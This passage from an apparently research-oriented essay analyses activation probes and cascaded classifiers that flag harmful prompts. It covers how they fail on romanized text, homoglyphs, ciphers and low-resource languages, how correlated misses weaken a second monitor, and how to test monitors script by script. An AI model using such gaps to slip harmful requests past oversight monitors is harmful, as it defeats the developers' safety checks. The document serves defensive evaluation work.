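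Combining tokens is only a partial solution, even on data that is unfamiliar or altered in ordinary ways. David and colleagues found that, on datasets left out of training, the MultiMax probe classified 82.1 percent of messages correctly, compared with 77.5 percent for a linear probe on the last token.

Kramár and colleagues report nine error rates, including rates for conversations with several turns, harmless security questions and jailbreaks. None is for a particular language or script. Their jailbreak set applies many automatic changes to harmful prompts, but they give only one combined result for each probe, so readers can't isolate the effect of any character changes. They cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended better than language models against messages in cipher.

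### When a second monitor helps

Google DeepMind's researchers also combined their probe with a Gemini model prompted to classify the request. The probe clears texts with low scores, flags those with high scores and passes only the uncertain ones to the slower model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash handling about 8 percent of cases, the combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone. They also report that a combination can beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of its cost. The confidence intervals were wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

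How much a second monitor helps depends on whether it misses the same texts. Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful messages in some script, monitor A misses 200 and monitor B misses 100. Both check every message, and either can raise an alarm. If p and q are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

pq + ρ √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

The square root is √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.12, which gives:

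| Relation between the misses | Correlation | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 20 |
| Partly shared | 0.3 | 56 |
| A misses everything that B misses | 0.67 | 100 |

In the last case, adding A to B catches nothing extra, although A catches 80 percent of the messages by itself.

An arrangement like Google's can do even worse in an unfamiliar script. Suppose A is the probe and scores 150 of its 200 missed messages so low that it clears them at once. B receives the other 50 and catches 45. The system misses 155 messages, more than the 100 that B would have missed alone. This could happen in low-resource languages, where Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts get lower scores. A developer could lower the score below which the probe clears messages in those languages, but B would then have to check more messages. Kramár and colleagues don't report how often their two monitors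 miss the same messages.

Monitors are more likely to fail together if they share a cause of failure. A probe and the model's own refusals both depend on how the model represents the request, so a weak signal in that representation can make both fail. Two text classifiers trained on the same machine translations may also make the same mistakes. A probe and a text classifier built on another model have less in common, and OMNIGuard and PolyGuard did best on different groups of languages. But average scores can't show whether two monitors miss the same messages, and both may do badly in a language with little text online.

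Checking a cleaned copy, as described earlier, is a useful second layer against homoglyphs but not for romanized text.

### How to test a monitor across scripts

The evidence justifies a test that changes one thing at a time. The main comparison should be the one suggested earlier for Serbian, with the same prompts, probe and threshold in both scripts. Hindi in Devanagari and Latin letters would be a harder and more common case, provided that people write the romanized version. Translating the prompts could then show how much changing the language adds to the effect of changing the script. Aziz and colleagues' collection is a good model for the translations because its test set has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages.

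All versions of a prompt should be together in either the training data or the test data, to avoid the advantage that probes had in Balani and Panda's tests.

Using the same prompts also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a monitor catches 40 of the 572 harmful prompts only in Latin letters and 20 only in Cyrillic. The difference is 20/572, or 3.5 percentage points, and its standard error is about

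√(40 + 20) / 572 = 1.4 points

The 95 percent confidence interval is therefore roughly 0.8 to 6.2 points, which excludes zero. If the two scripts had different sets of 572 prompts and the monitor caught about 85 percent of them, the standard error would be about 2.1 points, and the same difference could be due to chance.

The test needs two kinds of harmless text. One should closely match the harmful prompts in subject and wording, as in XSTest, and native speakers should check that each prompt is still harmless in their language. The other should be ordinary traffic, including brand names, mixed languages, informal romanization and mistakes. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40 percent of real messages to language models contain typing or grammatical errors. Developers should report results for the two kinds separately. The selected Gemini probe raised false alarms on 0.7 percent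 of ordinary short prompts but on 6.7 percent of harmless security questions.

Ordinary traffic is the right basis for a threshold, but a 1 percent false positive rate overall can hide large differences. If 95 percent of messages are in English and the monitor flags 0.7 percent of them, it could flag 6.7 percent of all other messages and still average

0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 6.7 = 1.0 percent

Developers should therefore report false alarms separately for each language and script. If the true false alarm rate for one combination is 1 percent, a test of 10,000 harmless messages would normally produce between 80 and 120 false alarms, which is precise enough to reveal a problem of that size.

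For each combination of language and script, evaluators should report the share of harmful texts the monitor catches at its current threshold and the share it catches at a threshold that flags 1 percent of that group's harmless messages. If only the second figure is good, separate thresholds for each group may be enough. But the system would then have to identify the language and script of each message, which is difficult when a message is short or mixes several. The test should include that step, because a romanized Hindi message mistaken for English would get the wrong threshold.

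Developers should also record each monitor's result for every text, so that they can count the texts that all the monitors missed. The most urgent of these are the ones to which the chat model gave a useful answer.
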